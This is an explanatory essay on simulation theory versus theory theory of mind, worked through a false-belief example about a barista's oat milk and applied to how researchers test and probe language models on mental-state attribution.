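# Simulation theory and theory theory of mind, and what they mean for testing machines on mental-state attribution

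## What are the two theories trying to explain?

To attribute a mental state is to represent another agent as having a belief, a desire, an emotion or some other state of mind. Philosophers and psychologists loosely call this mindreading, and they usually call the capacity for it theory of mind. Nearly everyone past early childhood has this capacity and uses it daily to make sense of what other people have done and to guess what they will do next. Theory theory and simulation theory are competing explanations of how people do this. According to theory theory, the person who attributes the state (the attributor) applies a body of information about minds, most of it tacit, to the other person (the target). According to simulation theory, the attributor reuses her own mental processes, with the target's situation as input. Philosophers began the current dispute in the 1980s, and developmental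 psychologists soon joined it. More recently, researchers who test language models have taken it up.

For a long time the two camps agreed on nearly everything except the mechanism. According to Lavelle's *Mindreading and Social Cognition*, both assumed that mindreading means attributing beliefs, desires and similar attitudes, that people do it to explain and predict behaviour, and that it underlies the vast majority of their dealings with one another. Lavelle doubts that it is so pervasive. People can queue for a bus or use a zebra crossing because they know the custom, without thinking about what the driver believes. Getting along with others is therefore not by itself evidence of mindreading, and a test has to use cases where knowing the custom doesn't help.

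### Belief, desire and action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve, who has just left his house. He wants a banana and believes that there are none at home but some at the local grocery. Anyone who attributes both this desire and this belief to him can explain why he went out, predict where he is going and meet him there. Both are needed, because without the belief he might look in the kitchen instead, and without the desire he would have no reason to go out.

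In *Folk Psychology*, Stich and Nichols (1992) outline how the mind produces such behaviour, in an account they admit is oversimplified. Beliefs come from perception and inference. Some desires, such as the desire for a drink, come from systems that monitor the body. A decision-making system uses beliefs and desires to decide what to do, then passes the decision to the mechanisms that control movement.

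Predicting an action from someone's mental states is easier than inferring the mental states from the action, because different combinations of belief and desire can produce the same behaviour. Stich and Nichols imagine a stranger who walks up to a restaurant table and speaks in a foreign language. He may have a question and think the diners speak only that language, or he may hope to impress them or make them laugh. To choose between these explanations, the attributor needs further information or some bias towards the less far-fetched ones.

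### Noor and the oat milk

Steve's case makes a poor test because his belief is true. Someone who knows where the bananas are, and knows that Steve wants one, can guess where he will go without considering what he thinks. Philosophers proposed a remedy in 1978, described in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000), which was to give the target a false belief, so that the facts and the belief lead to different answers. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into an experiment for children in 1983. In the best-known version of this false-belief task, Sally puts a toy in one place and leaves the room, Anne moves it, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, children of four and over mostly name the place where Sally left it, while three-year-olds typically name the place where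 it is now.

A more recent item, from a test set called BigToM, has the same structure. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues produced the set's 5,000 questions in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) by having GPT-4 fill in 200 story templates, each of which yields 25 variants. In this item, Noor, a barista, wants to make a cappuccino for a customer who asked for oat milk, and she fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker who did not hear the order replaces it with almond milk. The story ends: "Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk." Does Noor believe that the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk? The right answer is oat milk.

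The true-belief version changes only the final sentence, so that Noor sees the swap. The correct answer is then almond milk. Using both versions exposes rules that would pass only one of them.

| Rule for answering | Noor does not see the swap | Noor sees the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name what is in the pitcher now | almond (wrong) | almond (right) |
| Name what Noor first put in it | oat (right) | oat (wrong) |
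| Name what Noor last saw go into it | oat (right) | almond (right) |

A subject who merely reports the facts will fail the false-belief version, while one who overlooked the swap, or who always picks the milk that came first, will fail the true-belief version. Gandhi and colleagues therefore count a success on a false-belief version only if the subject also passes the matching true-belief version. This rule can lower a score considerably. In the hardest condition of BigToM, the story gives Noor's action (she goes ahead with the pitcher, or returns to the fridge for more oat milk) and the subject must work out her belief. With Noor's original belief stated in the story and no worked example, an early GPT-4 got 77 per cent of the false-belief versions and 62 per cent of the true-belief versions right, but it got both right on only 40 per cent of items. Nearly half of its false-belief successes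 were on items where it got the true-belief version wrong. People also found this condition hard, scoring 82 per cent on true beliefs and 72 per cent on false ones.

Still, the pair does not control for everything. A subject who has learned that "does not see" goes with the earlier milk will pass both versions on surface cues, without considering Noor's mind. The two versions also differ in their other demands. Bloom and German point out that a child who fully understands that beliefs can be false must still hold two locations in memory, resist the pull of the real one, and grasp that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should. They conclude that failure on a false-belief task is hard to interpret and that success is much more informative. However, success is evidence that someone can work out a false belief, but not evidence of how she does so.

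### The textbook and the wind tunnel

Stich and Nichols describe two ways an engineer could find out how a new aeroplane will behave at a certain speed. She can calculate the answer from the plane's specifications and a textbook of aerodynamics, or she can build a model and watch it in a wind tunnel.

According to theory theory, the attributor is like the engineer with the textbook. Stich and Nichols write in *Second Thoughts on Simulation* that all versions of the view hold that people predict and explain behaviour by drawing on stored information, or perhaps misinformation, about mental processes and what they lead people to do. Hardly anyone could recite this information. Theory theorists compare it to grammar, since speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ill formed without being able to state the rule it breaks. To work out what Noor believes, the attributor would use something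 like the generalisation that people believe what they have seen until they learn otherwise. From this and the facts of the story, the attributor concludes that she believes the pitcher contains oat milk.

On simulation theory, the attributor is like the engineer at the wind tunnel, but she uses her own mind as the model. She imagines that she filled the pitcher with oat milk and then turned to another task. She reasons from these pretend inputs without acting on the result, which simulation theorists call running her reasoning off-line. This leads her to the thought that the pitcher contains oat milk, and she attributes that thought to Noor. She doesn't need a generalisation about how people form beliefs, because her own reasoning produced the belief she attributes.

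Stich and Nichols point out a complication in this comparison. An engineer might save money by only imagining the wind tunnel, but an imagined aeroplane does nothing of its own accord. Unless she already had information about how planes behave, they say, her success would "be magic". Imagining a plane in flight is therefore a way of using a theory. Imagining a person need not be, because the attributor has a working human mind and can observe what it does. Even the real wind tunnel requires a little theory, however, because the engineer has to know which properties of the plane to copy. The attributor likewise has to leave out the swap when she imagines Noor's point of view, and simulation theorists need to explain how she knows to do this.

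### A misleading name

"Theory of mind" is an unfortunate name for the capacity both accounts aim to explain, because it suggests that theory theory is correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the name for this reason. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, used the term in a weaker sense, in which an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a "theory" because mental states can't be observed directly and whoever infers them can use them to make predictions. Someone who simulates Noor meets both conditions. Other researchers use "theory" in its full sense. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) take the defining feature of theory of mind to be a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. Readers comparing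 results across studies need to know which sense each study uses, because the stronger definition assumes part of what simulation theorists dispute.

Premack and Woodruff had already considered the rival idea. They showed a chimpanzee, Sarah, videotapes of a man struggling to reach bananas, and offered her pairs of photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. They wrote that she might have been completing a familiar sequence by association, attributing a purpose and some knowledge to the man, or putting herself in his place and picking what she would have done. They called this last possibility empathy, and reasoned that if it were the explanation, her choices should not depend on who the man was. But Sarah chose good outcomes for her favourite trainer eight times out of eight, and for a man she showed no affection for only twice out of eight. This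 is weak evidence against empathy because, as Premack and Woodruff suggested, she may have been choosing what she would like to see happen to each of them. They also conceded in a footnote that empathy may be indistinguishable from theory of mind if it includes imagining oneself as a different sort of individual, with that individual's knowledge.

Simulation theory in its modern form dates from 1986, when the philosophers Jane Heal and Robert Gordon independently published attacks on the prevailing view. *Replication and Functionalism* (Heal, 2003, a reprint of the 1986 essay) contrasts a "functional strategy", which treats other people as complicated objects with hidden insides, as one might treat stars or clouds, with a "replicative strategy", which Heal finds far more plausible. *Folk Psychology as Simulation* (Gordon, 1986) begins with how people predict their own actions. To predict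 what I would do if I heard footsteps in the basement, I pretend that I hear them and decide what to do. I predict someone else's actions the same way, adjusting for the relevant differences between us.

### The same answer from different processes

Gordon also argued that the false-belief findings supported simulation theory. He thought young children fail the task because they cannot yet pretend to be someone whose view of the facts differs from their own. Theory theorists attributed the same failures to the children's still inadequate theory of belief. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, judged that each side could give a principled account of the data, and that passing the task was not conclusive evidence for theory theory.

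Describing a capacity means saying what task someone can perform, while explaining it means saying what process she uses to perform it. Cognitive scientists treat these as separate levels of explanation because different processes can perform the same task. A correct answer about Noor shows that the attributor can get from this story to this answer, but she could have done so either by applying a theory of how minds work or by simulating Noor's mind.

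The two processes can give different answers in unfamiliar cases. The engineer's calculation and her model will agree at ordinary speeds, but they may disagree at a speed nobody has tried, because the textbook may lack a principle that now matters or the small model may differ from the full-sized plane in a way that was harmless before. Something similar can happen with Noor. Suppose the question is instead what she will believe once she picks up the pitcher. An attributor who would smell the almonds at once, and who simulates Noor without adjusting for any difference in their sense of smell, will predict that Noor discovers the swap. An attributor who relies on the generalisation that people miss changes they do not see will predict that she carries on making the coffee. The two gave the same answer to the original item, but now which of them is right depends on whether Noor can smell the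 almonds.

Premack and Woodruff expected unfamiliar cases to be the most informative for a related reason. They thought that an animal or a person can rely on existing associations in highly familiar situations, and that its expectations must come from something more general only in novel ones. For language models, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish behaviour-matching, giving the answers people give, from computation-matching, arriving at those answers the way people do. They want testers to pay more attention to computation-matching.

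### What a language model is, for the purposes of a test

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text by having it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and adjusting its internal settings to make the actual next token more probable. They then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. Training on text makes it hard to tell which cases are familiar to a model. Stories like Sally's appear in many books and articles, and Gandhi and colleagues wrote new items partly out of concern that the old ones were in models' training data.

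At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A tester can therefore record how much more probable "oat" is than "almond", which is more informative than the answer alone. Muchovej and colleagues used such probabilities to compare two tasks with the same logical structure. In one, a character stands next to a box, about fifty steps from a basket, and has beliefs about which fruit is in each and likes or dislikes for the fruit. The other replaces the containers with film screenings that start in 5 or 90 minutes, and the fruits with genres. They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on every combination of beliefs, desires and actual contents. In both tasks its predictions agreed best with a rule-based model of human judgement that weighs beliefs, desires and the walk or wait involved. But its probabilities in the two tasks were only moderately correlated, at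 0.48, whereas a single process that ignored subject matter should have produced a correlation close to 1. Checking agreement with human judgement on each task separately would not have revealed this mismatch. Some of it may arise because waiting an hour and a half is perhaps not quite equivalent to walking fifty steps. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, so the figure is no guide to current ones.

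Researchers can also study what happens inside a language model. The model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes long lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers can record the activations at each layer, and can change them while the model is working to see whether its answer changes. *Testing Simulation Theory in LLMs' Theory of Mind* (Aoki and Kawahara, 2025) examined two fine-tuned models with 80 layers each. The models answered 198 and 196 of 200 BigToM false-belief questions correctly, which leaves almost no errors from which to infer how they did it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) likewise criticises most earlier work for relying on behaviour, which does not reveal the mechanism.

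The mechanism inside a language model may be neither a theory of minds nor a simulation of one. In an undergraduate thesis, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Sahin (2026) traced how models solve classic false-belief problems and found components that mattered just as much when the outdated information was in a photograph as when it was in someone's head. Sahin suggests that the models may be using a general mechanism for detecting that a representation no longer matches reality. Such a mechanism would work equally well for Noor's belief and for a photograph of the pitcher taken before the swap.

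## How would a theory of mental states work?

A mechanism that handled Noor's belief and an old photograph of the pitcher in the same way would need no information specifically about minds. Theory theorists think the attributor has a good deal of such information. It is usually called folk psychology, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) notes that writers also use that name for the capacities the information is supposed to explain.

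### From principles to Noor's belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two sample principles, both of which hold only when other things are equal. Under the law of sight, a person who is in front of an object with her eyes on it will see it if her vision is working and the conditions are good. Under the law of the practical syllogism, a person who desires an outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about will decide to perform that action.

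These two laws are not enough to work out what Noor believes. The attributor also needs principles linking what Noor saw to what she believed then, and what she believed then to what she believes now. Carruthers, in *Simulation and Self-knowledge*, counts the relation between perception, background knowledge and belief as part of what an attributor knows. With simple principles of this kind added, the derivation might go as follows.

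1. Noor was looking at the pitcher as she filled it with oat milk, so she saw oat milk go in (law of sight).
2. People generally believe what they see, so she came to believe that the pitcher contained oat milk.
3. People keep a belief until they perceive, hear or work out something that conflicts with it.
4. Noor did not see the swap, and nobody told her about it.
5. She therefore still believes that the pitcher contains oat milk.
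6. She wants to give the customer oat milk and believes that using this pitcher will do that, so she will use it (practical syllogism).

If Noor sees the swap, step 4 is false. She then comes to believe that the pitcher contains almond milk, so by the practical syllogism she goes back to the fridge. The principles are the same in both versions of the story.

Step 4 comes directly from the story. If the attributor had learned from the story only that Noor's back was turned, the law of sight would not have helped, because it covers when people see something but not when they fail to. The attributor would have needed another principle about what is out of view, and perhaps one about hearing, since pouring milk makes a noise. Even this simple item requires more principles than the two samples suggest.

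### Knowledge that nobody can recite

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces theory theory to Wilfrid Sellars, who suggested in 1956 that people understand the mental through a folk theory rather than through direct access to their inner lives. David Lewis later argued that words such as "belief" get their meaning from platitudes about what causes mental states and what they cause. People can easily state such platitudes, but since the late 1970s psychologists and many philosophers have used "theory" for a structure of information that guides people's judgements without their being aware of it. Stich and Nichols doubt that Lewis meant to claim that people use his platitudes to predict one another.

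If nobody can state the principles, we need an account of what it would mean to know them. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, adopts one that Martin Davies developed from a suggestion by Gareth Evans. On this account, a person tacitly knows a theory if, for each of its propositions, a separate element inside her causes her to draw the conclusions that depend on that proposition from the relevant premises. Evidence for this comes from which of her judgements change together. Suppose an injury made her lose the principle that people do not see what happens outside their view. She should then make mistakes about Noor with her back turned, Sally outside the room and a card player whose opponent peeks at his hand, but her judgements about what people want should stay the same. Someone who had memorised the answer to each story separately could lose any one answer and keep the rest.

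Stich and Nichols use a broader definition, on which any stored information about minds counts as a theory. The information might consist of rules of thumb or typical cases, like what people know about cooking or good manners, and it might be stored in a network that contains nothing like a sentence. Other authors call it a theory only if it contains lawlike generalisations about unobservable states. Stich and Nichols regard this as a choice of words, but it affects what an objection can achieve. Showing that people use no psychological laws would refute the narrow version of theory theory, but on the broad definition it would hardly support simulation theory. The broad definition also fits awkwardly with Davies's account, because a network might store the information without having a separate element for each principle.

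### Where the theory comes from

Theory theorists disagree about how people acquire this information. Alison Gopnik, Henry Wellman and Andrew Meltzoff think that children construct it as scientists construct theories, by making predictions and revising their ideas when the predictions fail. Wellman holds that at about four, children replace a theory that beliefs simply copy the world with one that beliefs represent it and can misrepresent it. In later work with Laura Schulz, Gopnik proposed that children build theories of minds, and of everything else, using a general learning mechanism that picks out causes from patterns in data. She also thinks that scientists resemble children, and *Theory Theory To The Max* quotes her suggestion that "the greatness of individual scientists would literally come from their childishness".

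Nativists think that the core of the theory is innate and matures as the child grows. In Alan Leslie's version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a dedicated mechanism takes in information about what people do and produces descriptions with four parts: an agent, an attitude, the thing the attitude concerns and its content. For Noor the description would be that she (agent) believes (attitude) of the pitcher (thing) that it contains oat milk (content). By default the mechanism attributes beliefs that match the facts, so its first candidate would be that she believes the pitcher contains almond milk, and a separate control process has to suppress that candidate. Leslie thinks the mechanism operates from about eighteen months, when children begin to understand pretence, and that three-year-olds fail false-belief tasks because the control process is still immature. Leslie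 (2000) argues that the concept of belief comes before any theory of belief. People form opinions about what makes beliefs false, but they need the concept to do so.

Carruthers has several arguments against the view that children develop a theory of mind as scientists do. He thinks it would be astonishing if children working independently all reached the same theory at about the age of four. They do not seem to learn it from adults either, since adults hardly ever teach it and it appears not to vary between cultures. He also suspects that the view is close to incoherent, because a child who lacks the concept of false belief could not realise that her earlier theory was false, and so would have no reason to replace it.

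This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a learner can change her expectations when they fail without ever thinking of them as false beliefs. A mechanism that adjusts probabilities to fit data does this. The argument from agreement is better, though a defender of the child scientist can answer that children start with similar minds and grow up among people who behave in broadly similar ways. The order of the stages does not settle the matter, because Carruthers accepts much the same stages as Wellman and attributes them to maturation.

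### Knowing one's own mind

If people understand belief through a theory, they presumably apply it to their own beliefs too. Gopnik accepted this in 1993, arguing that people infer their own beliefs and desires much as they infer other people's, and that this feels like direct observation only because they have become expert at it. On this view, a child who cannot yet attribute a false belief to someone else should have similar trouble recognizing a false belief that she herself has just given up.

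Carruthers wants to keep the theory without making people infer their own thoughts from their behaviour. He compares self-knowledge to the way a doctor sees a tumour in the blur of an X-ray. The doctor makes no conscious inference, but she relies on her knowledge to see the blur as a tumour. Similarly, a person immediately recognises her current judgement as a state with a certain role in folk psychology. Long-standing beliefs need another step. To find out whether she believes that deforestation will be disastrous, she asks herself whether it will be, and notices what she judges. Carruthers can also explain why people are sometimes wrong about themselves. In experiments, people offered a row of identical items tended to choose from the right-hand side, and then said that the item they had chosen was brighter or more attractive. He thinks the reasoning behind such choices is not conscious,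 so people have to construct an explanation afterwards, just as they would for a stranger.

*Mind in practice* (de Bruin, 2010) describes a simpler theory that Nichols and Stich proposed in 2003. A monitoring mechanism copies a representation from the person's store of beliefs, puts "I believe that" in front of it, and returns the result to the store. Alvin Goldman, a leading simulation theorist, objected that this leaves out the hard part, which is how the mechanism identifies the state as a belief rather than, say, a desire. His own solution is an inner recognition of mental states, which he admits he cannot fully explain either.

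### A theory with numbers in it

The practical syllogism has a problem when someone has two ways of getting what she wants. If Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk, she can use it or fetch a fresh carton from the fridge. Either would get the customer oat milk, so the law as stated implies that she will decide to do both. The phrase "other things being equal" allows for exceptions but doesn't explain how she chooses. The relevant difference is that going to the fridge is more trouble.

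Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues built costs into their account of what people assume about one another, which they named the naive utility calculus (2016). They proposed that people expect others to choose the action whose reward exceeds its cost by the most. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum had already shown how an attributor could use a model of choice in reverse, to get from an action to the mental state behind it. The model gives the probability of each action for someone in a given mental state, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the state once the attributor has observed the action:

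P(state given action) is proportional to P(action given state) × P(state)

Suppose an attributor has heard nothing about who saw what. She assigns a prior probability of 0.5 to Noor believing the milk is oat and 0.5 to Noor believing it is almond. She also thinks that Noor would serve the milk with probability 0.95 if she believed it was oat, and 0.10 if she believed it was almond. Noor serves it. Multiplying each prior by the probability of serving gives 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 for oat and 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 for almond. Dividing 0.475 by their sum, 0.525, gives about 0.90, the posterior probability that Noor believes the milk is oat. If Noor had gone back to the fridge instead, that probability would have been about 0.05.

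The figures 0.95 and 0.10 can be calculated from assumptions about what Noor values. Suppose getting the customer the right milk is worth 5.2 units to her and a trip to the fridge subtracts 3. If she believes the pitcher contains oat milk, serving it is better than going to the fridge by 3 units. If she believes it contains almond milk, serving it is worth 0 and going to the fridge is worth 5.2 − 3 = 2.2, so serving is worse by 2.2. People do not always take the better option, and modellers commonly allow for this by setting the probability of an action at 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is its advantage over the alternative. An advantage of 3 gives 0.95, and a disadvantage of 2.2 gives 0.10. The attributor can now change one assumption at a time and see how that affects what she can infer from Noor's serving the milk.

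| What the attributor assumes | Serves if she believes oat | Serves if she believes almond | Prior for oat | Posterior for oat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| The trip to the fridge costs 5 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Noor does not care which milk the customer gets | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Noor probably saw the swap | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

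Serving the milk is weaker evidence about Noor's belief when the alternative is a nuisance, and it is no evidence if she doesn't care about the order. The law of sight and the other principles about perception determine the prior, which is how likely each belief was before Noor did anything.

In the last row of the table, most people would probably suspect Noor of not caring before they doubted that she knew about the swap. The model can reproduce this if the attributor is uncertain about Noor's desires as well as her beliefs. If indifference has a prior of 0.2, independent of what she believes, then once Noor serves the milk, the probability that she does not care rises to about 0.63, and the probability that she believes the milk is oat is only 0.16. A list of separate laws would not give this result, because getting it requires weighing belief against desire as explanations of a single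 action. The same model can also be used both to predict actions from states and to infer states from actions, and it works equally well for milk and for film screenings. This is why researchers testing machines look for this kind of consistency and abstractness.

Philosophers and modellers disagree about whether someone who reasons in this way is using a theory. To judge how likely Noor is to serve the milk, the attributor has to work out what a person with certain beliefs, desires and costs would choose. If she feeds Noor's beliefs into the system that plans her own actions, a simulation theorist can say that she is simulating Noor. If she consults separate information about how people plan, she is using a theory. Heal reports that Stich and Nichols draw roughly this distinction by asking whether the tacit theory is stored outside the practical reasoning system. The equations are the same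 in either case. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum found that their models closely matched people's judgements about the goals of moving figures. This is good evidence about what people compute, but it reveals little about how they do it.

### Vague laws and small children

De Bruin summarises three doubts that Goldman raised in 1989 about folk-psychological laws. Attempts to state the laws had produced weak results. This was strange if people use the laws constantly, as theory theorists maintained. It was also doubtful whether children aged four to six were sophisticated enough to use them.

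The comparison to grammar answers the first two doubts, since people can constantly use a principle that is hard to put into words. The inverse planning models also show that a precise version is possible, at least for small problems with a few beliefs and a few actions. However, somebody has to supply the list of possible beliefs and the value the customer places on oat milk, because the model doesn't generate either.

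Goldman objected that few mothers utter folk-psychological platitudes. Stich and Nichols reply that few mothers utter grammatical rules either, yet children master grammar. A nativist can add that a child need not work out principles she was born with. These replies show that Goldman's objection is not fatal, but not that small children have the theory. Goldman himself conceded that theory theory cannot be ruled out merely because nobody knows how children would acquire it.

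### Which beliefs are relevant?

Heal's more fundamental objection is that an attributor who predicts someone's conclusions by theory alone needs principles that pick out the relevant beliefs, whatever that person is thinking about. Suppose the customer takes a sip and says that the coffee tastes of nuts. Noor will probably conclude that somebody switched the milk, because she believes that almonds are nuts, that the café stocks almond milk and that a coworker was busy beside her. Thousands of her other beliefs make no difference, such as that the fridge door sticks, though that one might matter if she wondered how her coworker had got a carton out so quietly.

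Researchers in artificial intelligence met a version of this difficulty, the frame problem, when they tried to write down which facts a reasoner should take into account. Heal remarks that theory theorists have to suppose both that a finite solution exists and that everyone already tacitly knows it, which would be "a remarkable achievement" for a child. She does not claim to have proved that no such theory is possible, and she accepts that the attributor may know some generalities, for instance that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But she thinks the attributor has to think about the milk and the nuts herself to find out what particular beliefs will lead to in combination.

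Carruthers, though a theory theorist, accepts a good part of this. Anyone who believes that a brick is cubic will be surprised if it looks oblong from another side. To predict such surprises by theory, an attributor would need a clause for "cubic", another for "cow", another for "car" and one for every other concept people have. Carruthers finds it immensely implausible that anyone has learned such a theory, and more implausible still that it is innate. The attributor already has the concept "cubic" and can use it instead. He therefore allows simulation to fill in the details within a framework of theory. Stich and Nichols agree that people may often predict someone's inferences by making the same inferences themselves, but they think people might instead have a tacit theory of reasoning, and they want experiments to settle the question.

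*Rethinking Co-cognition* (Nichols and Stich, 1998) gives the most direct reply. It imagines Pam, a follower of an obscure religion, and Jack, an atheist who cannot understand any of it. Jack learns that Pam believes Sam's "kong" is "debinating" him from a hostile "bekong" that wants to undermine his "Clear". Jack cannot tell whether Pam will conclude that Sam will lose his Clear. Then someone tells him four more of her beliefs, including that kongs do not debinate people in Sam's condition and that, without this protection, hostile bekongs get what they want. Now Jack can work out that Pam will expect Sam to lose his Clear, although he cannot think that thought himself. Nichols and Stich argue that Jack could not predict this earlier because he lacked information about Pam's beliefs.

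Heal answered that Jack still shares something with Pam, because he follows the logical form of her beliefs. The case also fails to remove Heal's difficulty about relevance for a simpler reason, which is that Jack's informant picked out the four beliefs that mattered and left out everything else Pam believes. If Jack had been given all of Pam's beliefs in no particular order, he would have had to find those four among sentences that meant nothing to him, whereas another follower of the religion would probably have seen at once which ones bore on Sam's Clear. The attributor gets the same help in false-belief stories. The story about Noor is a few sentences long, and almost everything in it relates to the milk.

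## How would simulating another mind work?

Simulation theorists think the attributor doesn't need a theory of which beliefs are relevant, because her own mind picks out relevant beliefs whenever she thinks. She only has to think through Noor's problem instead of her own.

1. She sets aside what she knows about the swap.
2. She pretends that she filled the pitcher with oat milk and then turned to something else, and that she wants to give the customer oat milk.
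3. She reasons from these pretend inputs and arrives at the pretend belief that the pitcher contains oat milk.
4. Still pretending, she decides what to do. She decides to use the pitcher, but she doesn't reach for anything, because the process is running off-line.
5. She attributes the belief and the decision to Noor.

Someone who simulates another person's decision about whether to go to the fridge doesn't need to know the practical syllogism or put a number on the trouble of going, because she makes decisions and dislikes unnecessary trips herself.

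Davies quotes Alvin Goldman's two conditions for simulation to work. The attributor has to start from states similar to the target's, and a similar process has to drive both sequences of mental states, though she doesn't need to know what that process is. If Noor enjoys trips to the fridge because a friend works next to it, an attributor who doesn't know this starts from the wrong desires. If Noor is too tired to think straight, the attributor may start from the right beliefs and desires and still go wrong.

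Pretend beliefs also have to behave like real ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who imagines that Rome is in France. If she really believes that people in France speak French, she can conclude, within the imagining, that people in Rome speak French. The attributor also combines pretend and real beliefs when she simulates Noor, because she uses her real beliefs about milk and pitchers. She therefore has to set aside only her knowledge of the swap and whatever she has inferred from it.

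Simulation runs from beliefs and desires to a decision, so it suits prediction better than explanation. To explain why Noor went back to the fridge, the attributor has to guess a belief and a desire, simulate them, and check whether the resulting decision matches what Noor did. As with the stranger at the restaurant table, several guesses may fit, and the attributor cannot choose between them by simulation alone.

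### Goldman, Gordon and Heal

Simulation theorists disagree about the last step, from a pretend belief to a conclusion about Noor. In Goldman's version, the attributor first simulates Noor and forms the pretend belief that the pitcher contains oat milk. She then introspects, which for Goldman means that an inner mechanism uses the neural properties of this state to classify it as a belief. Finally, she judges that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk. Only this judgement is an attribution, and the simulation is one of its causes. On this account, the attributor must be able to recognise beliefs in herself before she can attribute them to others. Carruthers objects that there should then be animals or patients who can introspect but cannot attribute mental states to others, and he finds no evidence of any.

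Gordon leaves out introspection. He thinks the attributor can imagine being Noor, as an actor becomes a character, rather than just imagining herself in Noor's place. "I" in her imagination then refers to Noor. To find out what Noor believes about the milk, she asks whether it is oat. From Noor's point of view it is, so Noor believes that it is. Gordon took this idea from Gareth Evans, who thought that people find out their own beliefs in this way, much as in Carruthers's example of deforestation. *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection* defends Gordon's version using Wittgenstein's view that people who say what they believe are expressing the belief, not reporting something they have observed in themselves.

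This works neatly for belief, but Carruthers doubts that it extends to other states. Noor might hope that the customer will leave a tip, wonder whether he will, or fear that he won't. Asking "Will he leave a tip?" from her point of view does not reveal which she is doing.

Gordon also holds that imagining being Noor is already a way of representing her state of mind, before the attributor makes any judgement about it. Goldman, Heal and others reply that having a state is different from attributing it. For example, someone may start to feel disgusted on seeing a disgusted face without judging that anyone is disgusted. The reply seems right about this case, since sour milk could produce the same feeling in someone who is alone. It is less convincing against Gordon's case, in which the attributor deliberately imagines being a particular person.

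In Heal's version, an attributor works out what Noor will conclude from her beliefs about milk by thinking about the same subject matter, starting from the same beliefs. This makes no claim about inner mechanisms. Heal applies it only to thinking that proceeds by reasons, not to such things as the effects of a drug. Within that limit, she considers it an a priori truth that simulation has a substantial role in understanding people. Goldman treats simulation theory as a hypothesis in cognitive science, so experiments on the brain can count for or against his version, but they have little bearing on Heal's.

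### Resemblance and reuse

To test Goldman's hypothesis, researchers need to know what makes one mental state a simulation of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the proposed definitions with an example in which Lisa sees a yellow banana and someone elsewhere pictures one. The mental picture seems to be a simulation of Lisa's experience. The simplest explanation is that both are mental states and the picture resembles the experience in significant respects. But resemblance works in both directions, so by this definition Lisa's experience would also be a simulation of the picture, which is absurd. Goldman therefore added that the simulating state must be fulfilling one of its functions by resembling the other. Mental pictures plausibly have the function of resembling visual experiences, but visual experiences do not have the function of resembling mental pictures.

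Susan Hurley objected that this definition counts some theorizing as simulation. Rosanna, an imaginary super-reasoner, could produce a mental picture of a banana by working it out from her detailed knowledge of vision. Her picture would resemble Lisa's experience and fulfil its function, although she had done what theory theorists describe. Hurley proposed defining simulation by reuse instead. The same type of mechanism must produce both states, and the simulator must use it for something other than its primary job, as when someone uses her visual system to picture things rather than see them.

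Goldman also had a counterexample to defining simulation as reuse alone. While Lisa looks at a banana, someone else may be reusing his visual system to picture the Golden Gate Bridge. His mental image doesn't simulate her experience because the two are nothing alike. A combined definition requires both resemblance and reuse.

| While Lisa looks at a banana, someone else | Resemblance | Reuse | Combined definition |
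|---|---|---|---|
| pictures a banana with his visual system | yes | yes | simulation |
| works out a picture of a banana from knowledge of vision | yes | no | not simulation |
| pictures the Golden Gate Bridge with his visual system | no | yes | not simulation |

Heal thinks that no definition of simulation should mention mechanisms. People might have one mechanism for making real decisions and a second, working by the same principles, for pretend ones. Someone who used the second to work out what Noor would do would not be reusing the first, but it would still be natural to say that she was simulating Noor. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft answer that a single mechanism is the simpler hypothesis. They add that real and pretend beliefs influence the same imagined decisions, which would be hard to explain if separate mechanisms handled the two kinds of belief.

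There is good evidence that people reuse their visual systems when they imagine things. Some patients with brain damage do not perceive the left half of the space in front of them, and they also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. This does not show that people use simulation to attribute mental states. In *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think* (2009), the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe insists on a second condition, which she takes from Goldman. For a person to attribute a mental state by simulation, their own mechanism for having that state must be active when they consider someone else, and they must base the attribution on its output.

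### Holding back one's own view

Simulation theorists expect people to attribute their own beliefs and preferences to others unless they make an adjustment. This usually causes no errors between people in the same situation. When people notice a difference, they have to keep their own states out of the simulation. Someone who finds one candidate the obvious choice in an election may predict that an acquaintance will vote the same way, then remember things the acquaintance has said and imagine a different sort of person in the polling booth. This adjustment takes effort, so people should often do too little of it and make egocentric errors, such as answering that Noor believes the milk is almond. Psychologists call one kind of egocentric error the curse of knowledge.

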